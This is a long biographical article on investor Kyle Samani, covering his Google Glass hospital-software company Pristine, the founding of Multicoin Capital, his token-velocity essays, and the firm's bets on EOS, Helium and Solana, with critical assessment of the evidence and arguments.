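# Kyle Samani: from Google Glass software for hospitals to Multicoin Capital and Solana

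## What did Kyle Samani do before he invested in crypto?

Kyle Samani is an American technology founder and investor whose best-known investment is Solana, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions that many computers keep) designed for high speed and low fees. He began his career in software for hospital records, and in 2013 he co-founded Pristine, which made video software for Google Glass, a small computer worn like glasses. In 2017 he and Tushar Jain, a university friend, founded Multicoin Capital, an Austin investment firm that Fortune's *Multicoin Capital* describes as a major backer of Solana. Samani moved to an advisory role in February 2026. As of December 2026 he is chairman of Forward Industries, a listed company whose main business is holding SOL, Solana's digital currency.

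### New York and VersaSuite

Samani arrived at New York University in the late summer of 2008, intending to work in finance. He had been programming since he was 10, according to his speaker biography, Blockworks' *Kyle Samani*, but he didn't think much of it as a career. "I thought programmers were losers," he says in *Multicoin Capital*, a profile of his firm by Gabriele (2022). In his first week he met Jain, who also planned to work in finance. A few weeks later Lehman Brothers collapsed. Apple had opened its App Store that year, and Samani began reading the funding announcements of new technology companies every day.

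He stayed with his subjects, which the podcast Health Value (2014) lists as finance and management at the university's Stern School of Business. But he spent his senior year back in Austin, working at his father's company, VersaSuite, and flew to New York for exams. VersaSuite sold electronic medical records software, which hospitals and clinics use to keep patients' files. The timing was good, because the US stimulus law of 2009 paid doctors to adopt electronic records (as much as $40,000 each, by Jain's recollection). Samani was leading development there by the start of 2013, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How 3 Startups Found Success in the Current Digital Health Market* (2014). Jain had also joined VersaSuite, for about a third of what a bank would have paid.

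Both men left in May 2013 to start separate healthcare companies. Jain's company, ePatientFinder, helped doctors search their records for patients who could join clinical trials. Samani had seen Google Glass that spring, but Jain didn't want to spend years writing software for an unproven gadget. Samani later admitted to Gabriele that he had suffered from "shiny new object syndrome".

### Pristine and its product

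Samani's co-founder was Patrick Kolencherry, whom he had met in a high-school computer science class. They built software for Google Glass, which Hamilton (2014) described as a $1,500 headset with a camera and a transparent screen in the top-right corner of the wearer's view. It needed a constant wireless connection and ran for only a few hours of heavy use. Their first idea was to show medical records on the screen, but Samani said they "decided that wasn't going to be a super-compelling business." An anesthesiologist who had invested in the company talked them out of it, suggesting that hospital staff had more to gain from communicating faster with one another.

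Pristine's main product, EyeSight, used the camera on Google Glass. A doctor in an operating room put on Glass, and a colleague elsewhere in the hospital opened a tablet app that marked online users with green dots. About a second after tapping a dot, the colleague could see what the doctor saw, and the two could talk. In a blog post that MedCity News reprinted in the fall of 2013, Pristine described the need with the question, "Can you come over here and look at this?" A second app, CheckLists, used the screen instead to show clinicians the steps of a procedure while keeping their hands free.

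Pristine designed its software around HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which restricts how American hospitals and their suppliers may handle patients' information. Google's standard route for Glass apps, the Mirror API, passed everything through Google's servers. In *Pristine Nabs $5.5M To Expand Telehealth Through Google Glass* (Pennic, 2014), Samani called the API "pretty much unusable" for healthcare and said Google had told Pristine outright to keep health data off those servers. Pristine instead wrote software that ran on the headset, encrypted the stream and kept it on the hospital's network, behind its firewall. It also had a commercial reason, as Samani reckoned that a sale became ten times harder once a hospital began to debate whether its data would leave the building.

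Pristine had solved a real problem, one that others who tried Glass in medicine also faced. *Google Glass for Documentation of Medical Findings*, a forensic medicine study, warns that the preinstalled apps rely heavily on Google's network and give users little control over where data go. Paul Porter, an investigator on a trial of EyeSight at Rhode Island Hospital, told MobiHealthNews that other New England hospitals had looked at Glass and given up over encryption.

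### What the hospitals found

The first pilot began at UC Irvine Medical Center in the fall of 2013, in inpatient and outpatient surgery, intensive care and the gastrointestinal lab. Hamilton watched Leslie Garson, a supervising anesthesiologist, use a 7-inch tablet to follow a resident through a knee operation. Garson thought one supervisor might cover two residents at once and called the potential savings "phenomenal", but he worried about distraction, which he compared to texting while driving. Samani said the results were positive, but neither he nor the hospital gave figures, so the pilot is evidence only that the software worked in a live operating room and that some doctors liked it.

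Pristine had raised $350,000 by October 2013. In September 2014 it announced another $5.5 million from a group led by the Austin investor S3 Ventures, which included some of Pristine's clients. Pristine had more than 20 clients by then, according to Pennic, and Becker's Hospital Review counted 17 hospitals among them.

Medical journals published two hospital studies that used EyeSight. The first came from Rhode Island Hospital, which had bought two headsets for $2,400 each, according to Healthcare Dive. Samani's blog post *One Small Wink For Man, One Giant Head Nod For Mankind* based its whole case for the product on the fact that emergency departments see rashes at all hours, while dermatologists are usually in their own clinics or at home on call. Healio's *Patients preferred Google Glass over standard telephone consultation for ED dermatology evaluation* (2015) reports that the researchers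 screened 348 patients with a rash between March and July 2014, and that 39 met the criteria. Of these, 31 agreed to take part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Google Glass shows promise for dermatology care*. Each patient first got the usual consultation, a phone call to a dermatologist and sometimes an emailed photograph. Then an emergency physician wearing Glass examined the patient again while a dermatologist watched on a tablet.

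The patients liked it. Comstock, in *In small study, ER patients prefer doctors consult via Google Glass*, gives these answers from the 31:

| Patients' answer | Number of 31 |
|---|---|
| Confident in the video's accuracy and in their privacy | 30 |
| Satisfied overall | 29 |
| Would recommend it to others | 28 |
| Preferred it to the phone call and photograph | 23 |
| Preferred it to seeing the specialist in person | 7 |

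These opinions don't show whether the dermatologists got more diagnoses right. The Glass session was always added after ordinary care, so some of the preference may reflect extra attention from a specialist.

The second study, *The Feasibility and Acceptability of Google Glass for Teletoxicology Consults* (2015), also examined whether the video changed what doctors did. Emergency residents wore Glass at the bedsides of poisoned patients while senior toxicologists watched remotely. UMass Medical School (2015), where the work took place, confirms that the headsets ran EyeSight. The toxicologists rated sound and picture usable in 16 of 18 consultations (89%). They reported changing their management of the patient in 10 (56%) and recommended specific antidotes in six. According to the medical school's announcement, those six patients got antidotes they would not otherwise have received. This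 claim is stronger than the one in the paper's abstract, and it is hard to establish without a comparison group. The study is still the best clinical evidence that Pristine's software was useful, because changes in treatment matter more than patient satisfaction.

This evidence is still thin, as is typical of the field. *Smart Glasses for Supporting Distributed Care Work*, a later review of such studies, notes that researchers judged feasibility mainly from their own observations and user questionnaires. A hospital deciding whether to buy headsets for a whole department would have wanted to know about costs and outcomes, but the studies of 31 rash patients and 18 toxicology consultations provided little information about either.

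### "Here to stay"

By late 2014 the press was dismissing Glass as a failure. Twitter had dropped its app for the device and several executives had left Google. Samani replied on December 2 with *Google Glass in Healthcare Is Here to Stay* (2014), arguing that hospitals wanted Glass even if consumers might not. He wrote that Pristine and Augmedix, another company that made Glass software for doctors, were each rolling out headsets "in the hundreds", and that Pristine's pipeline of prospective sales was larger than ever.

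He then responded to the bad signs for Glass. He said the Glass Collective, a recently dissolved alliance of three venture capital firms, had only been a "marketing stunt", and Glassomics, a defunct incubator for Glass startups, had been somebody's side project. Google hadn't launched Glass to consumers, he said, because it was still refining the product.

Six weeks later, on January 15, 2015, Google closed the Explorer program, through which the public had been buying Glass. Samani took this as good news too. In *3 Facts Proving The Future of Google Glass in Healthcare is Brighter* (2015), he pointed out that Glass was leaving Google's research division to become a proper business unit under Tony Fadell, who had led the iPod division at Apple. He added that partners such as Pristine could still get as many headsets as they needed. Augmedix's chief executive, Ian Shakil, gave a similar account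 in *Google Glass startup not worried by today’s shake-up*, telling Primack (2015) that the partners had assurances of an "unfettered supply".

But their supply was of the old model. Shakil was already asking for a better battery and a faster processor, and said his company was pushing the existing one to its limit. *Evaluation of Google Glass Technical Limitations on Their Integration in Medical Systems* records that Google announced a halt to production that January and promised to develop an improved version. Pristine didn't wait for it, and by February had turned to Vuzix, a rival maker of smart glasses (Wearables Insider, 2015).

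Samani's December article holds up better on Google than on hospitals. Google did keep serving businesses, and Glass was still listed among the devices that ran EyeSight in 2017. But he hardly discussed how badly hospitals needed Glass, and his evidence of demand was his own company's sales pipeline, which consisted of deals that hadn't closed. Years later he told Gabriele that the lack of a hands-free display had turned out not to be among a surgeon's "top three most pressing problems". That explanation fits the original plan, which was to show records on a screen, better than it fits EyeSight, which addressed the problem of absent specialists. It doesn't fully explain why 17 hospitals never grew into a business.

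### The sale to Upskill

Pristine looked for other customers, and Gabriele writes that work for insurance businesses kept the company in business. AREA's *Pristine and Epson Collaborate on Augmented Reality for Field Services* describes a partnership to offer EyeSight on Epson's glasses, so that a technician could show a broken machine to an expert elsewhere. The product changed along with the customers. Pristine had once promised hospitals that nothing would leave their firewall, but by the end an executive at the company that bought it was praising EyeSight as "100-percent cloud-delivered" (AREA's *Jay Kim of Upskill on the Pristine Acquisition*).

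That buyer was Upskill, formerly APX Labs, which made software for smart glasses in factories and warehouses. Upskill (2017) announced the purchase on May 9, 2017, and named Coca-Cola, Bayer, Hershey and the oilfield supplier National Oilwell Varco among the clients it was gaining, but no hospitals. The companies did not disclose the terms (Technical.ly, 2017). Gabriele says Pristine sold "for scraps", and Samani says "No one made any money."

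Samani was no longer running the company by then. Upskill's announcement names Peter Evans as Pristine's chief executive, and The Org's *Peter Evans* says he held the job from 2015 to 2017. Later biographies tend to omit this. SALT's *Kyle Samani*, for instance, says that under his leadership Pristine reached "millions in revenue" and raised more than $5 million before the acquisition. The figures agree with other accounts, but a reader would think that Samani led the company until its sale and that the sale was a success.

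### Finding Ethereum

Samani probably discovered Ethereum, the blockchain that drew him into crypto, after handing over Pristine to a new chief executive but before the company was sold, though no source gives the date he stopped working there. Gabriele's profile places the discovery after the sale, when Samani had time on his hands. That order can't be right, because Gabriele also writes that Samani and Jain made personal crypto investments from 2016 and studied crypto for about nine months before the spring of 2017. That would put the discovery around the middle of 2016, most of a year before Upskill's announcement.

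Samani found crypto while looking for a startup to join or an idea of his own. He aimed to review at least a hundred companies a day on AngelList, a website that lists young companies by sector. He noticed that he kept drifting to the "blockchain" category, and that nearly every company in it was building on Ethereum.

A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers whose owners don't need to trust one another. Each computer keeps a copy and checks every new batch of entries against the same rules, so no single company or bank has to be in charge and nobody can secretly change past entries. The units that people own and trade on a blockchain are called tokens. Bitcoin, the first widely used blockchain, is essentially a record of who holds how many bitcoins. Jain had bought two bitcoins in 2013, for a few hundred dollars each, and thought they were cool but useless to someone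 who wanted to build things.

Ethereum addressed that complaint. Its white paper, by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, described a blockchain that would store programs as well as balances. These programs, called smart contracts, run as written whenever someone calls them. For example, a group raising money for a project can use a smart contract that collects everyone's payments, passes them on if the total reaches a target by a certain date, and otherwise returns them, without a bank or lawyer holding the funds. People pay to run these programs with Ethereum's own token, ether. To a software founder, Ethereum looked more like a new kind of computer to write for than a new kind of money, and Samani had seen Glass in roughly the same way.

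He read the white paper and sent it to Jain, and soon both had bought ether at around $10. They read about cryptography, monetary policy and Austrian economics, and regularly attended local bitcoin meetups. A future investor in their fund remembered Samani "owning the room" at those meetups. By the spring of 2017 they had what Samani called a "full-time internet hobby", and that August they announced Multicoin.

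## How did he build Multicoin Capital and a public following?

Neither Samani nor Jain had held an investing job before starting Multicoin. Their record was a few personal purchases, mainly of ether, which had risen from about $10 to more than $200. They could, however, offer analysis. In 2017 hundreds of projects were raising money through initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which a team sells a new token to the public, often before building anything. One of them, Dentacoin, proposed to reward people in tokens for looking after their teeth. Jain told Gabriele that the craze for a separate coin for every purchase was "the dumbest thing I'd ever seen." He recalled that there were only two notable crypto funds at the time, Polychain and MetaStable, and that neither published its research.

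### Research in place of a track record

Multicoin Capital's *About Us* dates the firm's founding to May 2017. Institutions had little interest in a field full of scams, so the founders raised money from friends, family and backers of their earlier companies, and added a good deal of their own. Working from their apartment, they had about $2 million by August for a hedge fund, a private fund that could buy and sell tokens on the open market.

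They published constantly on regulation, the betting market Augur and tokens they thought were overpriced, starting with Ripple. The writing brought in investors. Marcos Veremis, then a managing director at the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, found the firm because he "started reading their write-ups". In March 2018 Reuters named the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, Chris Dixon and David Sacks among the fund's investors. Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures joined soon afterwards, and years later told Jain why: "You guys are willing to be wrong in public."

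Multicoin's unusual portfolio was also a selling point. Most crypto funds owned bitcoin, ether and a few similar tokens, so an investor in one of them gained little by investing in a second. In 2019 Multicoin bought BNB, the token of the exchange Binance, near its low of $6, when most American funds avoided Binance because of its loose attitude to regulation. BNB traded at $388 in March 2022.

Multicoin's hedge fund lost 32.9% before fees in 2018, although bitcoin did worse. In March 2020 bitcoin halved in two days and Multicoin was, in Samani's words, "hit very hard". The founders then stopped trying to time the market and decided to stick to choosing tokens.

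### Adding venture funds

Multicoin's move into venture capital began in February 2018, when Yaniv Tal messaged Samani on Twitter after reading one of his essays. Tal was starting The Graph, a service for looking up data on blockchains. Samani was convinced after about 45 minutes of research, and Multicoin put 4% of its hedge fund into The Graph's first funding round. US regulators were cracking down on ICOs by then, and serious projects had begun to sell tokens privately, long before anyone could trade them. These holdings were a poor fit for a hedge fund, but Multicoin's investors asked for more of them, and in July 2018 the firm raised a separate venture fund.

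That fund was $17 million, according to The Block's *Multicoin Capital announces its third crypto fund worth $430 million*. A second fund of $100 million followed in May 2021, and the third in July 2022. A few months before the third fund, Jain had told The Generalist, Gabriele's newsletter, "We're not here to empire-build", and one investor guessed that the firm had turned away another $1 billion. Multicoin was still small beside rivals that were raising billions, but its third fund was more than four times the size of its second.

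Traditional venture investors typically wait seven years or more for a company to go public or find a buyer, whereas crypto investors can sell tokens soon after they launch (Weiss and Schwartz, 2025, *Crypto venture firms like Paradigm enjoy banner years*). Because they deal in assets that trade daily, many of the larger crypto venture firms have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as investment advisers. Multicoin registered in 2021, according to a letter its lawyers sent to the SEC (Xethalis and Leonardo, 2023). Jain managed the portfolio, risk and trading. Samani found and led deals, worked with founders and, later, lobbied policymakers in Washington.

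Because the firm is registered, readers can follow its size through its filings, which Weiss (2026) continued to track in *Top crypto VCs like Paradigm and a16z see portfolio values shrink*.

| Date | Assets under management | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | about $2 million | Gabriele |
| Spring 2018 | about $50 million | Gabriele |
| 2021 | nearly $9 billion | Weiss |
| End of 2023 | $3.808 billion | the firm's own brochure |
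| End of 2024 | about $5.9 billion | calculated from filings |
| 2025 | nearly $2.7 billion | Weiss |

The $5.9 billion figure, still the latest annual one in May 2025, applies the 56% growth that Weiss and Schwartz found for 2024 to the total Multicoin Capital gave for the end of 2023. Their article prints "nearly $600 million", which looks like a typo for $6 billion. The swings in assets mostly follow token prices, and Weiss warns that assets are a poor measure of a venture investor because a good one eventually sells and returns the money.

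### "Understanding Token Velocity"

Samani made his name with *Understanding Token Velocity* (Samani, 2017), an essay published on December 8, 2017. CoinDesk, a crypto news site, ran it the same day under the title *The Blockchain Token Velocity Problem*. Samani criticized the claim, which he said was in basically every token pitch, that the price must rise with demand because the supply of tokens is fixed.

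His argument is based on the equation of exchange, MV = PQ, which economists use for money. For a token used as payment, M is the total value of all the tokens. V is velocity, the number of times the average token changes hands in a year. PQ, price times quantity, is the value of everything people buy with the token in that year. Dividing both sides by V gives M = PQ/V, so for a given amount of spending, the faster the tokens circulate, the lower their total value.

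Samani used the example of an imaginary ticketing platform where fans buy $1 billion worth of tickets a year with its token. If people hold each token for 10 minutes at a time, it changes hands 52,560 times a year, and all the tokens together are worth about $19,000. If they hold each token for a month, it changes hands 12 times a year, and the same ticket sales give a total value of about $83 million.

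Samani expected something close to the 10-minute case. Fans think in dollars, so they would buy the token only when they wanted a ticket, and the venue would immediately swap it back into dollars. Neither has a reason to risk a fall in price by holding the token. Even if the platform eliminated ticket fraud and became the world standard, people who had bought the token as an investment would see little of the benefit.

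He then wrote that transactions could grow a million-fold while the value of the network stayed constant, which doesn't follow from the formula. If people keep holding tokens for 10 minutes and ticket sales double to $2 billion, the tokens are worth about $38,000 instead of $19,000. The value stays flat only if people also hold each token for half as long, and Samani gave no reason why they would, beyond a general reluctance to hold it.

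His remedies all gave people a reason to keep a token. One was to share profits. If a token pays its owner $1 a year, it yields 10% at a price of $10 and 20% at $5, so a fall in price attracts buyers who want the income. A network could also require deposits. For example, an online casino platform might make operators lock up tokens to cover large wins. Concert venues could offer the best tickets to fans who had held tokens for some time. The hardest remedy was for the token to become a store of value like bitcoin, which people hold because they expect it to keep or gain value.

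The remaining remedy, burn and mint, came from Factom, a blockchain for storing records. Customers destroyed ("burned") a fixed $0.001 worth of tokens for each record, and the system issued 73,000 new tokens a month to the computers that ran it. If customers store 73 million records a month, they burn $73,000 worth of tokens, which matches the new supply when the token price is $1. If they store twice as many, the two match at $2, so the price should follow use of the network.

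In February 2018 Samani went further in *New Models for Utility Tokens*, the essay that Tal had read, and recommended "work tokens" wherever possible. A company deposits these tokens to earn the right to do jobs for a network, and receives jobs in proportion to its deposit. Samani estimated that Filecoin, a network for renting out disk space, would be worth between $1.1 billion and $3.6 billion if its token were only a means of payment, but $137.5 billion with work tokens. For the larger figure, he assumed that Filecoin would win an entire $110 billion market and that half its revenue would be profit. In a note at the end, he conceded that he was comparing apples and oranges.

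The essay listed Civic, an identity-checking project, among the tokens with a velocity problem, even though Civic's founder, Vinny Lingham, had become a partner at Multicoin two months earlier. It exempted the tokens of smart contract platforms such as Ethereum and EOS, on the grounds that people might come to hold them as a store of value. Multicoin's most important bets, including Solana, were on such platforms. Samani's theory was a good reason to avoid most of the tokens on sale in 2017, but it was little help in choosing between Ethereum and its rivals.

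### Locklin and the economists

Locklin (2018), in *Token Economics*, denied that slowing a token's velocity raises its price. Neither he nor Samani was neutral, since Locklin was writing for Basic Attention Token, whose online advertising token was on Samani's list, but the objection is serious. MV = PQ is true by definition, because V is defined as PQ divided by M. If people decide that a token is worth keeping, its price rises and its velocity falls, and the equation can't show that the slower circulation caused the higher price. Forcing people to hold a token might also drive customers away, which would lower PQ too. This criticism weakens Samani's formula more than it weakens his practical question of why anyone would want to hold the token.

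The economists Holden and Malani examined the velocity problem in *The ICO Paradox* (2019), a working paper published in Management Science in 2022 as *An Examination of Velocity and Initial Coin Offerings*. They trace the problem to an earlier post by Buterin, credit Samani with expanding on it, and note that Locklin had found errors in Samani's formulas. In their model, a company sells tokens that customers must use to buy its product. A faster, cheaper blockchain makes the product more attractive, so sales rise, but it can also lower the token's price because each token changes hands more often. If a transaction takes time s to verify, velocity is 1/s. As s approaches zero, velocity approaches infinity and the token's price approaches zero, however well the product sells.

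This supports Samani's worry, but in an extreme form. The model assumes that people pass tokens on as fast as the blockchain allows, but they may keep them for months hoping for a gain. As Holden and Malani say, whether a particular improvement raises or lowers the price is an empirical question.

They also disagreed with Samani's view that work tokens were a better remedy than burn and mint. In their model, work tokens don't solve the problem, because people who have to lock up tokens for longer want more pay, and customers bear the cost. Of the three remedies they examined, only burn and mint looked promising. The network keeps tokens out of circulation for a while after paying the people who verify transactions, which lowers velocity without raising their pay.

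### EOS

Samani had lost patience with Ethereum by February 2018. By his count, its plan for handling more transactions had changed three or four times in two years. The previous November, CryptoKitties, a game in which players traded cartoon cats, had clogged the network and raised fees sharply. EOS promised high speed and no fees but would rely on fewer computers. Its developer, Dan Larimer, had already built two blockchain projects that people used, and the EOS token sale had raised $4 billion.

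Multicoin published its case for EOS in April 2018 and announced that it had invested. The token traded at $15.34 that day. Samani and Jain then promoted it relentlessly on Twitter, where most of their audience disliked the idea. "The system became unusable within six months," Samani later told Gabriele. The firm sold its EOS at the end of the year, and he thinks it "probably sold the bottom".

Samani's essays had taught investors to ask whether people had a reason to hold a token. EOS gave them one because they needed to own tokens to get capacity on the network. The investment failed because the network didn't work well enough, which Samani couldn't have learned by analyzing the token's design. He had relied instead on Larimer's record of finishing projects. Veremis, one of Multicoin's investors, said that EOS "eventually led them to Solana", and Gabriele argues that months of studying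 EOS had prepared the firm to see the potential of another fast blockchain.

### Helium

Helium was a closer match for Samani's ideas. It pays people in tokens to buy and run wireless hotspots, which form a network that devices such as sensors can use to send data. Its founder, Amir Haleem, had contacted Samani after reading one of his posts. In 2019 Multicoin put more than 11% of its venture fund into Helium, invested through its hedge fund as well, and spent three months helping Haleem design the token. They used a burn-and-mint design, in which customers pay for data by destroying tokens. Multicoin bought 75 hotspots for the launch in Austin, and Jain said Haleem made the firm pay full retail price.

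Helium's token rose from $1.30 at the start of 2021 to a high of $55.22. In March 2022 all Helium tokens, including those not yet issued, were worth $5.1 billion. In July the technology investor Liron Shapira pointed out on Twitter that customers were paying only about $6,500 a month for data. Samani replied that such customers take a long time to win.

That is believable, and Samani knew it from selling software to hospitals. But it doesn't explain the price. Revenue of $6,500 a month is $78,000 a year, and the tokens had been worth about 65,000 times as much in March. Samani had argued that under burn and mint, the price should follow use of the network. By that reasoning, nearly all of Helium's value that spring must have been a bet on future customers. He had defended Pristine in much the same way in 2014, by pointing to future sales.

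Helium did show that strangers would buy and install equipment to earn tokens, and Multicoin made this an investment theme, which Jain named "proof of physical work". Hivemapper, for example, pays drivers in tokens to record streets with dashboard cameras. Paying in tokens solves the problem of supply, but it doesn't bring in customers.

### Record returns, at 2021 prices

Gabriele's profile opened with the claim that Multicoin "may be the best-performing venture fund of all-time," referring to its $17 million fund from 2018. An investor in the fund gave Gabriele its results as of the third quarter of 2021, and Multicoin declined to comment. The fund, whose biggest winner was Solana, had paid out $47 for each dollar invested and still held $42.10, for a total of $89.10 after fees.

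Those prices date from near the top of the market, before the losses of 2022, so the $42.10 was never secure. Multicoin also paid part of the $47 in tokens, and investors who kept them were still exposed to the risk. But the payouts alone were extraordinary compared with Union Square Ventures' celebrated 2004 fund, an early investor in Twitter, which had returned about 14 times its money. It is fair to call the Multicoin fund one of the great venture successes, but whether it was the best ever depends on the date of the prices used. The fund was also tiny. Its $100 million successor had a very good but not historic return, up five or six times before fees by September 2021.

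The hedge fund did well too. L1 Digital invested $4.5 million over several years from 2018, and its managing partner, Ray Hindi, valued the stake at $115 million in early 2022.

### Arguing in public

By then Samani was well known for quarrelling on Twitter (now X), where he wrote long arguments, attacked Ripple, Litecoin and above all Ethereum, and championed the tokens his firm owned. He and his colleagues also ran campaigns around single ideas. In early 2022, for example, several of them added "composability" (the ability of programs on one blockchain to call one another) to their Twitter names because they thought Solana was better at it than Ethereum would be.

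He also made his case on podcasts, sometimes to sympathetic interviewers. When he and Jain appeared on Capital Allocators, the interviewer was a partner at Evanston Capital, which had chosen Multicoin for its portfolio.

One investor told Gabriele that some founders had found Samani "dismissive, rude, and aggressive", but founders he had backed were devoted to him. Roneil Rumberg of Audius, a music streaming service in Multicoin's portfolio, said that plenty of people had bad things to say about the firm, but added, "Not one of them is a founder in their portfolio." However, these founders had a reason to support Samani, since they gained from his attacks on their rivals.

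Critics' more serious complaint was that Multicoin wanted to use its following to profit from EOS. When an investor with a large following praises a token he owns, his followers may buy it and push up the price, and he can then sell to them. A defender told Gabriele that the charge would make sense only if the firm sold the tokens it promoted, "But they don't exit." Multicoin did exit EOS, about eight months after recommending it. But it apparently sold at a heavy loss, so bad judgment is a likelier explanation than a scheme to profit from followers.

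Samani's other defence was disclosure. Multicoin announced its EOS investment alongside its argument for EOS, and did the same in July 2020 with the token of Huobi, a Chinese exchange. Readers knew that he had an interest, but not how large it was or when it changed. According to the small print under the Chinese edition of Samani's velocity essay, the hedge fund "does not disclose positions in publicly traded digital assets". Someone who bought EOS on his advice in April 2018 had no regular way to find out that Multicoin was selling in December.

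## Why did Multicoin back Solana, and how did the bet turn out?

Multicoin first bought SOL in May 2018, according to Multicoin Capital's *The Solana Thesis* (2025). It had published its case for EOS only a month earlier, so it backed Solana well before EOS disappointed it. It paid $0.04 per SOL in this seed round, a price that Edith Yeung, another early investor, confirms in Blockworks' *Lightspeed Newsletter*. Solana was almost two years from launch, so Multicoin could judge only the idea and the team. Anatoly Yakovenko led the team, and most of its engineers had worked together at the chipmaker Qualcomm.

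In July 2019 Multicoin led a further $20 million round. *Multicoin Leads $20 Million Round for Speed-Focused Solana Blockchain* (2019) lists Foundation Capital and Slow Ventures among the other investors, who received SOL tokens for their money. According to DL News, Samani said on a podcast in December 2021 that Multicoin had bought SOL in three private rounds, at $0.04, $0.20 and $0.23.

### A clock that nobody has to trust

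Multicoin published two essays about Solana that July. The more technical one, *The Separation of Time and State*, was by Samani's colleague Ryan Gentry (2019). Gentry's starting point was that the computers sharing a blockchain have to process the same transactions in the same order. Suppose Alice has $100 and tries to send $100 to Bob and $100 to Carol. Only the first payment is valid, so computers that process the two in different orders will have different records of who has the money.

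Google's Spanner database has the same problem, which Google's engineers solve by synchronizing atomic clocks across its data centers. A blockchain can't rely on such clocks because anyone can join, and a dishonest member could lie about the time. Bitcoin uses its blocks as a clock instead. Each block contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the block before it, which proves that it came later. But Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes, and the record doesn't change in between. A 1-megabyte block holds at most 4,000 transactions of 250 bytes each, or about seven a second. Bigger blocks would shut out people with ordinary computers, and more frequent blocks would produce more rival versions of the record.

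Solana's clock, proof of history, keeps running between blocks. A computer calculates a hash, then the hash of that hash, and so on. Nobody can find the millionth result without working out the 999,999 before it, so a long chain of results proves that time has passed. To timestamp a payment, the computer mixes it into the chain. If Alice's payment to Bob goes in at step 300,000 and her payment to Carol at step 500,000, anyone can see that the payment to Bob came first. Checking the chain is much faster than making it, because a checker can split it into a thousand pieces and test them all at once.

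Gentry argued that a shared clock would let computers pass transactions along continuously instead of stopping to agree on the time. He reported that Solana's test networks, with 200 computers on five continents, were handling more than 50,000 transactions a second.

The essay partly overstated what the clock could do. Proof of history shows the order in which a computer recorded the payments, which may differ from the order in which people sent them. Solana's computers take turns as leader, and the leader chooses which payments to record first. The other computers must then vote on whether to accept the result. Helius' *Consensus on Solana* therefore describes proof of history as a tool for synchronization rather than a way of reaching agreement.

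Solana's engineers later decided they could do without the clock. In *Alpenglow*, Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer (2025) announced a redesign that would remove it and the voting system built around it. The combination had worked but was complex and hard to improve, according to Blockworks' *Solana eyes Alpenglow for next-gen consensus layer*. The computers that run Solana adopted Alpenglow on October 21, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Validators Adopt Anza’s Alpenglow Upgrade Targeting 150-Millisecond Finality* (2026).

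The upgrade aims to cut the time before a transaction becomes irreversible from about 12.8 seconds to 150 milliseconds (Faridi, 2026, *Solana’s Alpenglow Upgrade Activates October 21, Targeting 150ms Finality*). In 2019, Gentry had given an average of 1.5 seconds for the test networks. The 12.8-second and 1.5-second figures may not measure the same thing, because Solana also has a quicker, provisional confirmation. Still, the live network was slower than a reader of the 2019 essays would have expected.

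### One system or many

Samani wrote the other essay, *The World Computer Should Be Logically Centralized*, about what this speed was for. He argued that a blockchain should look like a single computer to the people writing programs for it, however many machines run it. Ethereum's developers were planning to raise capacity by sharding, or splitting the blockchain into parts that process transactions separately. Others were building "layer 2" systems, which handle transactions outside the main blockchain and report back to it. Samani thought both would leave programmers with problems the blockchain should have solved for them, such as working out which part held a customer's money.

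Moving tokens between shards also takes time. If Alice on shard A sends tokens to Bob on shard B, the computers on A must prove that they have destroyed her tokens before the computers on B create new ones for him. Gentry wrote that this would take six minutes under Ethereum's design at the time.

Jain's favorite example was an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell on an exchange. "You can't shard an order book," he told The Generalist. Suppose the cheapest seller on shard A wants $101 for a token and a seller on shard B wants $100. A buyer on A either pays the extra dollar or sends an order to B, where someone else may take the offer before the order arrives. Professional traders who quote prices on both shards have to keep updating two lists and may have to honor an old price on one of them.

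Splitting the chain also makes it harder to combine programs. On a single blockchain, a lending program can seize a borrower's collateral, sell it on an exchange and repay the lender in one transaction. If any step fails, none of it happens. If the exchange is on another shard, the price may drop after the lending program seizes the collateral but before it can sell it. This is what Samani and Jain meant by losing composability.

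The argument is good for trading but weaker for activities that rarely need to interact, such as games. Samani also objected that no sharding or layer 2 system was working beyond "proof-of-concept scale", but Solana didn't meet that standard either, because it was still a test network. He expected it to launch that October and to benefit from Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency. Solana launched in March 2020, and by 2021 Samani was saying that Libra didn't seem to be working.

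### The case for layers

Ethereum's supporters knew that splitting things up had drawbacks, but they accepted them to keep the blockchain easy to check. Hasu, a pseudonymous crypto researcher, made this case to Samani in a 2021 episode of the podcast Uncommon Core, *Is Solana Decentralized Enough?* He argued that if most of the computers that produce blocks conspired to break the rules, users who checked the blocks themselves could reject them, but only if an ordinary computer could keep up. By then Ethereum's plans centered on rollups, a kind of layer 2 system, and Hasu pointed out that people who don't use a particular rollup don't have to check its transactions.

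Samani replied that a blockchain needs enough independent computers to prevent censorship, and that beyond this point developers should focus on making it pleasant to use. He guessed that 10,000 would be enough. Solana had about 600 computers voting, and he gave such networks an 85–90% chance of passing 10,000 within three to five years. In January 2025, nearly four years later, he described Solana as a network of "thousands of nodes".

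Samani also gave Hasu the useful example of Bitcoin miners who, some years earlier, had taken a shortcut and begun to produce invalid blocks, which other people's computers caught. Samani thought the danger was smaller on Solana, where nobody gains by racing to produce blocks, and that 10,000 block producers could police one another. That may be true, but users would still have to trust the producers, and Hasu wanted users to be able to check for themselves.

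They also disagreed about hardware. Samani said that Solana's rules set no minimum and left the matter to the market, then conceded that anyone joining with a weaker computer than recommended "won't keep up". Each computer's turn to produce blocks lasted about two seconds, and by his recollection the typical one succeeded only about 85% of the time. Hasu said this would push out smaller operators, who lose income whenever they miss a turn. Samani agreed that it tended to do so, but expected engineering work to cut the failures by half or two-thirds within two years.

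Outages did more damage to Solana's reputation. Samani had explained on the podcast that Solana was designed to keep producing blocks even when its computers hadn't yet agreed on earlier ones. That September the whole network stopped for about 17 hours after bots flooded it with transactions, and in February 2024 it stopped again for about five. Samani had argued for a single system, but when such a system fails, every exchange and lending program on it stops at once. His general defense was that new systems take years to tune, which was why Solana's developers still called the network a "beta". Faridi's report shows they were still using the label in October 2026.

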